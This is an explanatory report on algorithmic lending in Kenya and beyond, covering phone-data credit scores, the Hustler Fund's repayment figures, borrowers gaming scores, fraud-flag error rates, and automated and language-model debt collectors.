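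The study shows why a lender with both commercial and social aims may drift towards the commercial one. A lender can see the profit on every loan, but to measure the effect on borrowers' incomes, it has to compare groups of people whose incomes vary widely for other reasons, which takes far more data. According to Altiorem, the study suggests that lenders will get better at targeting profit faster than at targeting benefits to borrowers, and that regulators or investors may have to enforce the social aims.

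### Women and people with thin records

Practitioners in Nairobi told Mwesigwa and colleagues that most people with no credit information at the bureaus are young people or rural women. Phone data can help lenders assess them, but women often have less phone data too.

For her Oxford thesis, *The Gendered Algorithm*, Smith (2025) interviewed people who build and manage such scores and surveyed customers of a Kenyan lending app. She found that developers and managers did not adequately consider how gender affects people's use of phones and credit. She argues that a model that ignores gender, combined with a focus on profit, can favour financial and digital habits more common among men.

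A repayment model can turn away creditworthy women without using gender as an input. Suppose a lender's past borrowers include 1,000 people who use their phones very little, 800 of them men and 200 of them women. Eighty percent of the men repaid. Many of the women used their phones lightly only because they shared one with relatives, and 92 percent of the women repaid. Because the model can't distinguish the women from the men, it predicts the combined repayment rate of 82.4 percent for all light users. The lender needs 87 percent to break even, so it refuses all light users from then on, including women who would have been profitable customers. It also stops collecting repayment data on light users, which might have led it to treat them differently.

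If the model could use gender, it would approve the women and refuse the men. A 1974 law forbids lenders in the United States from refusing credit because of gender, but they could look for an input that explains why someone's phone use is light.

The example shows how exclusion could happen, and Smith's interviews suggest that developers might not notice. Neither shows how many women Kenyan lenders wrongly refuse. Kenyan men are 16 percentage points more likely than women to borrow from a mobile-money provider, but this gap could have several causes, such as women applying less often or finding the terms harder to follow. In a 2021 national survey cited in the Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025), 71 percent of men correctly read a text message about the value and cost of a transaction, compared with 62 percent of women. To separate these causes, a lender would need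 to publish applications, approvals and repayment by gender.

Smith's survey of the app's users gives a more favourable picture of what happens to women who get access, as both men and women reported benefits. But it leaves out people who never managed to use the app.

Phone records can also describe the wrong person. Phone companies reissue numbers after a period of inactivity, and an engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues that one number may have had six or seven owners. Someone who buys a SIM card can inherit a previous owner's default and even their negative listing. Fraud checks can also count against people who share a phone, since Moonshot treats several borrowers on one device as a warning sign.

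### How far phone records widen access

The case for phone data rests partly on the study by Björkegren and Grissen, which handled selective labels unusually well. The South American phone company they worked with wanted to learn which customers were risky, so it offered monthly billing to people with all kinds of credit records. Among those who switched, 41 percent had close to the worst possible bureau score and another 15 percent had no bureau record. A cautious lender would probably have refused most of both groups, and would have turned away many good customers, because the bureau data barely predicted who would pay.

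Models based on phone records ranked people without a bureau record about as well as they ranked everyone else. Björkegren and Grissen calculate that if the company had approved people without a bureau record only when their predicted risk was as low as that of the safer half of customers with one, 6.6 percent of those approved would have defaulted. The default rate for that safer half was 8.3 percent. The sample had only about 1,060 people without a bureau record, and the 6.6 percent comes from just some of them, but it is good evidence that having no credit history does not make someone a bad risk.

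The company did choose customers who used their phones a good deal, and the researchers could not obtain its selection rule or any data on the people it left out. To test whether the method would work for lighter users, they deleted transactions at random until the records looked like those of people who spent less. The models began to perform worse only when spending fell to about $1 a month, which meant deleting 96 percent of the transactions.

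This suggests that a fairly short record is enough to score someone, but it does not show that light users behave like heavy users with most of their calls missing. A woman who borrows her brother's phone twice a week may have a different pattern of calls from anyone in the sample, and her calls may relate differently to repayment. Björkegren and Grissen found that gender alone barely predicted repayment, but that finding also comes from heavier phone users.

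The models may also need frequent updating. When the researchers trained standard models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the AUC fell from 0.71–0.76 to 0.60–0.63. A more cautious version, which compared only customers who had switched in the same week, held up better. All the phone-based models still outperformed those using bureau data.

The customers were paying phone bills, which people may treat differently from cash loans, since the company could cut off their service if they did not pay. Grissen also worked for the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab, which arranged the partnership and develops alternative credit scores, so it had an interest in a good result.

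After the pilot, the phone company introduced a score similar to the one Björkegren and Grissen proposed. Unless it kept approving some people with poor scores, its repayment data from then on will have had selective labels.

Their results are compatible with those of Athey and colleagues because the two studies use different baselines. A lender that uses phone data can approve more people than a bank that refuses everyone without a credit history, but a policy of lending only to the most profitable applicants will still favour some groups over others when compared with a lottery, however good the data. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite an estimate, from a draft report for the World Bank and its private-sector arm, that alternative data could raise the share of small Kenyan businesses visible to lenders from 40 to 75 percent. A business is visible if a lender can score it, but the lender may still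 refuse the loan.

### The Hustler Fund: a first loan for almost everyone

Kenya's government took the opposite approach with the Hustler Fund, launched on 30 November 2022. Almost any adult citizen could apply with an identity card, a mobile-money account and a SIM card that had been in use for over 30 days. The fund's designers left out signals such as betting, and the fund did not report defaulters to the credit bureaus. First-time borrowers could get 500 shillings, about $4, for 14 days. More than 16 million people signed up in under three weeks.

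Critics often cite a default rate of 68.3 percent from the Kenya Human Rights Commission, a civil rights group that wants the government to scrap the fund. The figure dates from December 2022, and the first loans were due only on the 14th of that month. In the group's data, daily repayment rates ranged from 32 to 59 percent between 14 and 20 December. A repayment rate of 32 percent leaves 68 percent of loans unpaid, so the default figure probably reflects the worst day of that first week, when no borrower could have been more than about a week late.

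Later figures are much lower.

| Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Loans not repaid, according to the Kenya Human Rights Commission | 68.3% |
| June 2023 | Money lent that was still unpaid | 34% |
| June 2023 | Money lent that was more than 90 days late | 26% |
| March 2026 | Money in default | 15% |

The June 2023 shares are calculated from the Auditor General's totals, which the Kenya Human Rights Commission reprints. The Commission gives the first share as 32.4 percent, but 10.95 billion shillings unpaid out of 32.02 billion lent is 34 percent. Gakii (2026), in *Borrowers can now repay Hustler Fund loans using bonga points*, gives the most recent figure, 12.5 billion shillings in default.

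The default rate fell to 15 percent mainly because the fund kept lending to people who repaid, so the fall does not mean that most early defaulters eventually paid. If the 12.5 billion shillings of unpaid debt is 15 percent of total lending, the fund had lent about 83 billion by March 2026. That is about 51 billion more than in June 2023, while unpaid debt had grown by only about 1.5 billion, or 3 percent of the new lending. The default rate on the newer loans may be higher than 3 percent, since some people will have paid off old debts in the meantime.

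In allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the minister in charge of the fund attributes a rise in repeat borrowing to better repayment discipline. Selection is at least as likely an explanation, because the fund freezes the accounts of people who are 30 days late, so repeat borrowers are the people who have been repaying.

Repayment looks worse when measured by the number of borrowers instead of the amount of money. In June 2023 about 14.2 million loans were more than 90 days late, and they averaged only 579 shillings. Many must have been first loans that the borrower never repaid. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that in 2025 a senior official said about 5 million of the fund's 26 million borrowers were paying "really well".

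The estimated loss to taxpayers depends heavily on the default rate used. The Kenya Human Rights Commission put the fund's cost at 71.5 percent of the money lent. It added the 68.3 percent default rate to the government's borrowing and operating costs, then subtracted the 8 percent interest that borrowers pay. Kajilwa (2025) reports in *Numbers don't lie as Hustler Fund's viability questioned* that the responsible minister dismissed the claim. With the 15 percent default rate, the same formula gives about 18 percent. Both figures are rough, because the formula adds annual interest rates to a one-off loss.

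### Why so many people did not repay

The fund ignored signals like betting, and the engineer who described its design to Mwesigwa and colleagues thought this had contributed to its failure. Other practitioners agreed that people who bet heavily are more likely to default. But the fund also differed from commercial lenders in several other ways, so ignoring these signals may not fully explain why it failed.

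Borrowers had little to lose by defaulting. The fund did not report them to the bureaus, and the Kenya Human Rights Commission notes that they could get around a frozen account by switching to another phone company. Losing access to future loans is a weak threat when the next one may be only a few hundred shillings. Two weeks is also a short time to earn a return on a loan. Some borrowers reportedly saw the money as a reward for supporting the government and did not think they had to repay it.

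Government lending can produce different results. Kenya's Women Enterprise Fund recovered 92 percent of its loans between 2018 and 2023, while the Uwezo Fund, which lends to groups of women, young people and disabled people, has recovered only about 41 percent since it began. These funds lend in different ways to different people, so comparing them does not show which of the Hustler Fund's features mattered most.

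The government could have tested changes to its lending rules on randomly chosen applicants. It could have given 10,000 of them limits based on a score that included betting, told another 10,000 that it would report defaults, and given a third group 30 days to repay. With loans of 500 shillings, each group would have risked at most 5 million shillings. By June 2023 the fund had 8.2 billion shillings more than 90 days overdue and no way to tell which of its rules was responsible.

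The fund partly solved the problem of selective labels by lending to millions of people whom other lenders would have refused and recording whether they repaid. President William Ruto says the fund now bases larger loans on a borrower's repayment history, and that nearly a million people qualify for up to 150,000 shillings (Kamau, 2026, *Ruto*). People who repaid a 500-shilling loan may have gained access to credit that no bank would have given them.

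The records are less reliable for people who did not repay. Someone who ignored a 500-shilling loan because she thought it was a gift might well repay a bank, but the fund's records list her as a defaulter. If other lenders start using this data, as one Kenyan data company has proposed, they may refuse her without finding out whether she would repay them.

### Access as a target

The number of people a fund reaches is a proxy objective too. The government cites 28 million borrowers, but the cheapest way for a fund to raise that number is to make very small loans to as many people as possible. The Kenya Human Rights Commission argues that 500 to 1,000 shillings is too little to start or expand a business, and says the fund has had no measurable impact on enterprise or jobs. But its study relied on existing data and interviews, with no comparison group, so it can't rule out that the loans helped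 some borrowers, for example to buy a day's stock or a child's medicine.

A refusal harms an applicant only if the loan would have left her better off. The Nigerian trial suggests that this is true of some people, since applicants whom the lender would normally refuse reported better well-being after approval. It can't be true of everyone, and a count of borrowers includes those whom the loan harmed. The fund could have learned more by making a random group of applicants wait a few months for their first loan and comparing how they and the other applicants were living at the end of the wait.

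## Borrowers who learn the score, and the fraud checks built against them

A data scientist at a large Kenyan bank told Mwesigwa and colleagues that customers can manipulate a transaction-based loan limit once they understand that a busy account raises it. For example, a customer could send her brother 5,000 shillings every morning and have him send it back every evening. After 30 days her account would show an extra 150,000 shillings in deposits, but she would be no better able to repay a loan.

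### How a signal loses its value

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender from the earlier example, which charges 150 shillings on a loan of 1,000 and breaks even if about 87 percent of borrowers repay. Half the applicants have busy accounts, and 92 percent of them would repay. The other half have quiet accounts, and 70 percent of them would repay. The lender approves only the applicants with busy accounts and earns 29,000 shillings.

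Then 200 people with quiet accounts hear that busy accounts get approved, and they start moving money back and forth. The lender now approves 700 people, of whom 600 (about 86 percent) repay, and it loses 10,000 shillings. When it retrains its model, it may find that people with busy accounts are no longer profitable and refuse the original 500 too, although their behavior hasn't changed. In practice, several digital lenders restricted lending after people gamed their systems, according to *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023).

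The example assumes that the people who move money around are as risky as others with quiet accounts. If they were unusually well organised and 90 percent of them repaid, about 91 percent of all 700 would repay and the signal would still be useful.

Some ways of raising a score also make repayment easier. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which getting larger digital loans was among the top five reasons people saved in mobile-money accounts. Borrowers who save to raise their limit can use that money to repay, unless they have already withdrawn it.

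Outright fraudsters can study a score too. The same paper recounts a 2015 news story about a man who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to generate data and work out a lender's approval rules. He then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

### Caps, secrecy and retraining

The Kenyan bank limits how much its customers can gain from gaming its own score. Its final score weights the credit bureau's score at 85 percent and the bank's own at 15 percent. If both ran from 0 to 100, a customer who raised the bank's own score from 20 to 100 would add only 12 points to the total. The bank separately checks what each customer can afford.

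Most of the score now depends on bureau records, which many young people and rural women lack. The cap that protects the bank from manipulation therefore also reduces how much a good transaction history can help someone without a credit record.

Lenders also keep their scores secret. Moonshot, the Nairobi start-up, told Mwesigwa and colleagues that it had found an input that let it account for sports betting, but asked them not to reveal it. Secrecy makes the scores harder to game, but it also prevents honest applicants from learning why a lender refused them or correcting a mistake.

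A third defence is to retrain the model as borrowers' behaviour changes. One large Kenyan bank updates its models for repeat customers every month. But each new model is trained on how borrowers responded to the previous one, and they may respond differently to the new one.

Björkegren and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which one input predicts well but is easy to manipulate. The first model relies heavily on that input, people manipulate it, and the next model gives it almost no weight. The input then looks useful again in the data, so the third model relies on it again. The models are still swinging back and forth after 1,000 rounds. Each looks accurate on its training data but does badly in use.

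The researchers chose settings in which manipulation would do a lot of damage. When they simulated retraining with the costs of manipulation they had measured in Kenya, retraining worked well for about four rounds, and then the models became less accurate. The decline was small for a model that predicted income, but a model that predicted scores on a reasoning test ended up less accurate than if they had never retrained it.

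### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured those costs in a field experiment, first reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They wanted to train a model that would stay accurate even if people knew exactly how it worked. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of how each person used their phone. The app imitated a lending app, but it paid small rewards because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans.

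In some weeks participants received a flat payment whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers compared these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

Their model assumes that each further change takes more effort than the last. Changing a behaviour by d actions a week costs a participant ½ × c × d², where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. If the app pays b shillings per action, the participant does best by choosing

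d = b ÷ c.

The estimated c for sending a text message was 0.035, so a reward of one shilling per message would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more a week. For making a call, c was 0.48, so the same reward would lead to only about two more calls a week. The number of calls received was even harder to change, since it depends on other people.

Rewarding one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the final model ignores them. Some direct effects were also estimated imprecisely. In a simpler analysis, a reward of one shilling per text increased texts sent by an estimated 24.5 a week, with a standard error of 16.

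### How the adjusted model works

People differ in how easily they can game the model. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as one at the 10th percentile. Subtracting 29 texts from each person's total would correct for gaming only if everyone responded to a reward by sending exactly 29 more. A high score could therefore mean that someone is the kind of person the model is meant to identify, or merely that she is good at gaming.

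A standard model chooses the weight on each behaviour that best fits how people normally act. The adjusted model chooses weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With one behaviour, it looks for the values of a and b that minimise the average of

[y − a − b × (x + b ÷ c)]²,

where y is the true value, x is the person's normal behaviour, b is the weight and c is that person's cost of changing. A standard model leaves out the b ÷ c. Because people's costs vary, a large weight on an easily changed behaviour adds a lot of noise, and the adjusted model usually reduces it.

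The table shows the result for a reward that depended on whether the app predicted that a participant had a high income. Weights are in shillings per action.

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Standard weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

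Under the standard model, a typical participant who knew the weights would send about 11 fewer texts a week. Under the adjusted model, the weight on texts sent would lead her to send only about three fewer. The weight on calls changes little because calls are harder to manipulate.

The adjusted model may increase the weight on an easily changed behaviour instead of reducing it if the people who find gaming easiest are also the people the decision-maker wants to select, because gaming then carries useful information.

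### How much better it did

In the final stage, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be paid according to a standard or an adjusted model. Some saw the model's weights and had an earnings calculator, while others knew only what the app was meant to predict. The table shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid if its predictions had been correct.

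| | Standard model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| All targets, weights secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| All targets, weights disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Income only, weights disclosed | $3.68 | $3.48 |

With the weights disclosed, the adjusted model's error was 11 percent lower than the standard model's across all targets, a statistically significant difference. For income alone it was 5 percent lower, which could easily be due to chance. Compared with keeping the standard model secret, disclosing its weights raised the error by 23 percent, while switching to the adjusted model and disclosing its weights raised it by 9.3 percent.

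Participants who did not know the weights mostly failed to game the model. In 61 percent of the researchers' estimates, their behaviour moved in the wrong direction. However, each challenge lasted only a week. Borrowers can experiment for months and share what they learn, so a lender would probably find it harder to keep its weights secret.

The experiment may overstate how much a lender would gain. The researchers tested eight targets, including income, marital status and intelligence, but not loan repayment. Half of the targets were measures of how much people had called or texted in the past, and paying people to change their phone use could easily distort these measures. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) write in the paper's online appendix that they chose targets partly because the two methods produced different models for them, so the results may not be representative. Phone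 use also explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income.

A lender could try the method without a long experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, using the guesses still made the income model considerably more accurate, though it slightly worsened the model of reasoning ability.

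Even if the adjusted model works for lending, it protects only the target the lender chose. Accuracy also doesn't measure the effort people put into gaming the score. If everyone could game it equally well, they might all spend hours doing so without making the predictions less accurate. Customers would be worse off, but the lender would have no reason to change the score.

### What raises a fraud flag

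Fraud checks can combine several signs, all of which may have innocent explanations.

| Sign | What it could reveal | Who else it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Several borrowers or phone numbers on one handset | One person applying under several identities | Relatives or neighbours who share a phone |
| Many applications in a few days | Someone testing the lender's rules | Someone who keeps trying after a mistaken refusal |
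| A new SIM card | A borrower who changed numbers to escape a debt | Someone who lost her phone |
| An old debt linked to the phone number | Someone who has defaulted before | The new owner of a reissued number |

The man with 30 SIM cards might well have triggered the first two signs. But Moonshot's check for several borrowers on one handset could also catch honest people. Mwesigwa and colleagues point out that sharing a phone is common in rural areas and among poor people in towns, whom these lenders say they want to reach. The researchers infer that the check makes this habit look risky, but they do not report how many people who share phones Moonshot refused.

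Reissued phone numbers cause a different kind of error, in which the lender attributes a real default to the number's new owner. An engineer told Mwesigwa and colleagues that most lenders identify borrowers by phone number and often fail to update their records when a number changes hands.

At the Kenyan bank that gives 85 percent of the weight to the bureau score, a previous owner's negative listing could count heavily against the new owner, regardless of her own transactions. A lender could catch some of these mistakes by checking that the name and national identity number on the old loan match the applicant's. Kenya requires people to register their SIM cards, and the government sells access to its population database, so the information exists, but it may not be easy to bring together. A former employee of a large phone company said that Safaricom has "no one source of truth" for customer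 data, which is scattered across several databases.

Once a check flags an application, the lender can ask for more proof of identity, offer a smaller loan or refuse. Refusal is the cheapest option for a loan of a few dollars that an algorithm decides in seconds. The lender also has a reason not to explain the refusal, because doing so would help real fraudsters. An honest applicant who doesn't know what went wrong may try again with another SIM card on the same phone, which looks more suspicious.

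Lenders can find it hard to tell afterwards whether a fraud flag was right. A victim's complaint may reveal a stolen identity, but nobody can directly observe whether a borrower intended to repay. If a lender trains its fraud model using everyone who never paid anything as examples of fraud, it will count someone who lost her job the day after borrowing as a fraudster. And if it refuses everyone it flags, it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

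### Why most flags can be wrong

A fraud check that judges most applicants correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan and 2 percent of the applications are fraudulent. If the check catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest applicants, it flags 180 fraudulent applications and 490 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
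|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people flagged, 490 are honest, so about 73 percent of the flags are wrong. Honest applicants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a large group. The check is still informative, since 27 percent of the people it flags are fraudsters, compared with 2 percent of all applicants. A flag therefore justifies a closer look at an application, but it is weak grounds for assuming fraud.

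The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 percent of applications were fraudulent, only a third of the same check's flags would be wrong. If fraud fell to 0.5 percent, perhaps because the check deterred fraudsters, about 92 percent would be wrong. The share of wrong flags can therefore rise as a check reduces fraud, even if it flags honest applicants at the same rate as before.

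The errors may also fall mainly on one group. Suppose a tenth of the honest applicants share a phone, and the check wrongly flags 30 percent of them, or 294 people. It also wrongly flags 196 of the other 8,820 honest applicants, or about 2 percent. The overall error rate is still 5 percent, but people who share phones receive 60 percent of the wrong flags. They may be flagged again each time they apply, because they still share a phone.

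### What a fraud-loss target leaves out

Lenders can judge a fraud check by how much money they lose to fraud. This measure leaves out the honest applicants whom the check wrongly refuses, because someone who never receives a loan cannot add to the loss.

Suppose each fraudster takes 1,000 shillings and repays nothing, and honest applicants would bring the lender an average profit of 58 shillings each, as in the earlier example where 92 percent repaid. The table compares the check above with a stricter one, which catches 95 percent of the fraud but wrongly flags 12 percent of honest applicants. In both cases, the lender refuses everyone the check flags.

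| | No check | Original check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters approved | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| Honest applicants refused | 0 | 490 | 1,176 |
| Money lost to fraud | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Profit lost on honest applicants | 0 | 28,420 | 68,208 |
| Total cost to the lender | 200,000 | 48,420 | 78,208 |

The original check is well worth having. It saves the lender 180,000 shillings in fraud and costs it about 28,000 in lost business, even though most of its flags are wrong. But a manager whose only target is fraud losses would choose the stricter check, which halves them, and would do even better on that target by refusing everyone. The stricter check would cost the lender almost 30,000 shillings overall and turn away another 686 honest people.

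Here the target harms the lender as well as its applicants, so a lender that counted wrong refusals would have a commercial reason to relax the stricter check. But it still wouldn't know how much the loans were worth to the people it refused. If each of the 490 would have gained 200 shillings, like applicant C, the original check would cost them 98,000 shillings in total, more than three times what the lender loses by refusing them.

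All of these rates are invented. Mwesigwa and colleagues show what lenders look for, and the evidence shows how honest people could come under suspicion. But there are no measured false-positive rates for Kenyan lenders' fraud checks, and no good estimate of how many people have lost access to credit because they share a phone or inherited someone else's number.

A lender could estimate how many flagged applicants are honest by choosing 400 of them at random and asking them to prove their identity in person or on a video call. If 73 percent proved honest, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. This would work best for stolen or invented identities, since someone can use her own name and still not intend to repay. To learn about those cases, the lender could give a small loan to some of the applicants who passed the identity check. Repayment would suggest that the flag was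 wrong, though a default would not prove fraud. The lender could also record who shares a phone or has a recently reissued number, to see whether its mistakes fall mainly on them.

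## How lenders get late borrowers to pay

When a borrower misses the due date, the lender decides how often to contact her and how hard to press. It usually judges these decisions by how much money they bring in, which leaves out much of collection's effect on borrowers and the people around them.

### What a collection model maximises

The usual collection objective is the money recovered minus the cost of recovering it. *Dynamic credit-collections optimization* (2019), which deals with overdue credit-card accounts, expresses it as a total that the bank should minimise: the balance still outstanding plus the cost of the collection effort. For a single late borrower, a lender can compare its options by

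net recovery = amount owed × chance of repayment − cost of contact.

Suppose a woman owes 1,000 shillings and is five days late. The table gives invented figures for four options. The last column expresses the distress to her and to other people as a sum of money.

| Action | Chance she repays | Cost of contact | Net recovery | Harm to her and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 0 | 300 | 0 |
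| Text reminder | 40% | 1 | 399 | 0 |
| Text and two calls to her | 50% | 20 | 480 | 10 |
| Text, two calls to her and calls to five of her contacts | 55% | 45 | 505 | 400 |

A lender that maximises net recovery will call a late borrower's contacts. This earns the lender 25 shillings more than calling only the borrower, but causes 390 shillings more harm, some of it to relatives and colleagues who never borrowed anything. Net recovery doesn't include this harm or what the borrower gives up to pay, such as her rent money.

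Even the money recovered can be hard to define. Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *JUBILEE*, simulated a million loans. The lender could do nothing, send messages, phone or visit, and could also offer a discount. They ranked collection policies by two measures. The first was the balance of each recovered loan minus the discount initially offered, even if the borrower later paid under a different offer. The second was the cash that borrowers paid. A policy of visiting borrowers ranked last by the first measure and highest by the second. Neither measure included the cost of the visits or the borrowers' welfare. The simulation does not represent any real lender's loans, so it provides little evidence about whether visits work, but it shows that a policy's rank can depend heavily on the choice of target.

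### Reminders

The mildest tool is a text message. *Behavioral Messages and Debt Repayment* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 7,063 late-paying customers of a large Colombian bank. Receiving a message made them 4 percent less likely to be late, and messages that appealed to social norms had larger and longer-lasting effects. The messages worked best on customers with higher credit scores. In a second experiment, they did not stop punctual customers from falling behind.

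A reminder helps a borrower who has forgotten to pay, because it saves her a late fee. A lender that depends on late fees has less reason to send reminders in time. Texts can also do harm that would not show up in repayment data. This may have happened with the notice about future credit that Burlando and colleagues tested alongside repayment plans.

### Choosing whom to call

Phone calls cost more than texts, so lenders ration them, and computers have helped them do so for decades. In 1989, according to the American Economic Association, researchers at the credit-card company GE Capital challenged its collection managers to recover more money than a computer could. Until then the company had mostly followed set rules, moving from increasingly severe recorded messages to live calls. Wang's *Data-driven Consumer Debt Collection via Machine Learning and Approximate Dynamic Programming* describes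 a newer method that chooses each day's calls to maximise the debt recovered in the long term when the number of calls is limited.

To choose which late borrowers to call, a lender needs to predict how much a call would raise each borrower's chance of paying, not just who will repay. Suppose two borrowers each owe 1,000 shillings and the lender has time for one call. The first has a 75 percent chance of paying without a call and an 80 percent chance with one. For the second, the chances are 15 and 40 percent. A lender that calls whoever is likelier to repay will call the first borrower and gain 50 shillings on average, when calling the second would gain it 250.

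Better choices about whom to call can increase repayment. *Algorithmic Decisions in Debt Collection* (Zhou, 2024) reports a Dutch trial in which a collection agency randomly divided 7,839 borrowers into two groups in June 2020. Collection officers decided whom to call in one group, and an algorithm decided in the other. The same team made the calls in both. The algorithm achieved higher repayment with fewer calls, partly by finding useful signals in collectors' notes on earlier conversations.

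Boltz (2024), in *Law Review (Economics)*, notes that the study also found that discussing the consequences of not paying had little effect on repayment. If that is true elsewhere, lenders could drop many of their warnings without reducing repayment much.

Fewer calls probably meant less nuisance for the borrowers as a group. But the trial's only registered outcome was repayment, so it can't show whether the extra money came from people who could spare it. The agency designed and ran the trial itself. Zhou registered it more than three years after it ended, so the registration doesn't show which comparisons the agency had planned in advance.

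Most lenders can judge collection methods only from their old records, which can mislead them. Collectors tend to put more effort into difficult cases, often for reasons they do not record. Intensive methods then look less effective than they are, because they were used on people who were unlikely to pay anyway. When Prado and colleagues built this pattern into their simulation, standard estimates of the value of the policy of visiting borrowers were about a fifth too low. Estimates from randomly chosen actions avoided this error but were much less precise.

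### Automated callers

Software can also make the calls. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese online lender that had used automated callers since 2018. People could easily tell that the synthetic voice was a machine. The caller told the borrower what she owed, usually asked her to pay within two hours, and sorted her answer into one of seven categories. If she said she couldn't pay, it might suggest borrowing from family or friends. It also warned of consequences such as a worse credit record, and sometimes mentioned contacting the people she had named as emergency contacts.

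The researchers made two comparisons. The first was a regression discontinuity around a cutoff of 300 yuan (about $42) in remaining principal. The machine kept nearly all debts at or below the cutoff, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. The second was an experiment on larger debts, in which the lender randomly chose whether people called from the start or took over after the machine had called for four days. The table shows how much less of the overdue payment the lender had recovered when it used the machine.

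| Days after the due date | Machine kept the case | Machine called first, then people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points less | 9 points less |
| 30 | 9 points less | 0.8 points less |
| 360 | 5 points less | 0.7 points less |

The first comparison understates the early gap, because the machine also made most of the first calls on debts just above 300 yuan.

In the experiment, borrowers the machine called first were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those called only by people, 60 percent missed the next monthly payment. The share was 2.3 percentage points higher for those the machine called first, and the gap was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment. Borrowers who happened to get an inexperienced human caller, or a first call at the weekend, also paid less at first, but they caught up within days or weeks. The lasting damage may therefore be specific to machines. However, even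 these weaker human calls worked much better than the machine's, so Choi and colleagues could not rule out that an equally ineffective person would have done the same damage.

On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise the machine that they would pay than to promise a human caller. Those who did promise the machine were 20 percentage points less likely to pay that day than those who promised a human. The researchers suggest that breaking a promise to a machine feels less wrong.

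That explanation makes it harder to say which caller is better for borrowers. In an experiment in *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026), 3,514 people in several European countries read a collection call with either a human or an AI assistant. Those who read the AI version reported less stigma (2.09 versus 2.40 on a five-point scale) but found the process slightly less fair. Two of the three researchers work for a collection firm, and reading a script is very different from owing money. Still, the shame that makes a human caller unpleasant may be part of why the call works, which would give a lender that maximises recovery a reason to preserve that shame.

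The Chinese study does not show whether borrowers were better off with one caller than the other, because the lender's data do not include how borrowers found the money. Missing later payments also hurts borrowers, who pay more in late charges and may end up with a record of default.

Automation also lowers the cost of contacting borrowers, which is the only part of the collection objective that discourages a lender from calling again. On the first day of calling, human callers rang each borrower about six times and the machine rang about five times, and most calls went unanswered. The human callers cut back sharply over the following months, but a year after the due date the machine was still making almost two calls a day to each borrower who had not paid. More frequent calling can also increase repayment. When the lender randomly assigned borrowers to callers, those whose callers left shorter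 gaps between calls repaid slightly more on the first day.

### Newer voice agents and negotiators

These results come from callers that followed a fixed script in 2021 and 2022, and newer systems are much more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed a British policy question with either an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI shifted their views 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did, and 5.6 points more than people who had qualified through a four-round persuasion tournament.

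A modern voice agent might therefore match or beat human collectors. But these conversations were in text, and none of the participants owed money. If borrowers feel less bound by a promise to a machine, better arguments may close only part of the gap between machine and human collectors.

Some research measures how well newer collection agents follow the law. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026) describes a Thai voice agent that must confirm it is speaking to the debtor before it mentions the debt. It can say only sentences from an approved catalogue, which prevents it from improvising a threat. Training raised the number of test scenarios it passed from 15 to 40 out of 43. Such an agent could protect relatives who answer the phone, but a lawful call can still lead someone to pay with money she needs for food.

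*Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated negotiations in which one language model acts as the collector and another as the debtor. They negotiate the discount, the first payment and the number of instalments, and a simple model then projects the debtor's finances for two years. For one simulated debtor, projected assets become negative under a six-month plan but not under 12-month or 18-month plans.

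The researchers found that recovering more debt, or recovering it faster, often went with worse finances for the debtor. The table gives three of their results. The health index is higher when the debtor spends less time in severe financial difficulty and has more stable assets.

| Collector | Debt recovered | Debtor's health index |
|---|---|---|
| Two finance professionals (average) | 98.5% | 0.74 |
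| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.2% | 0.79 |

The professionals recovered more than GPT-4o did and left debtors better off, so lenders can collect more without harming borrowers. A good negotiator can find out what someone is able to pay and set the instalments to match.

A badly chosen target could still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. In *Everyone is unique*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called DebtGPT on a reward that combines how much the agreement favours the creditor with how well the conversation went, which another language model scores on qualities such as empathy and respect. The reward does not include affordability, although an earlier training step favours feasible proposals.

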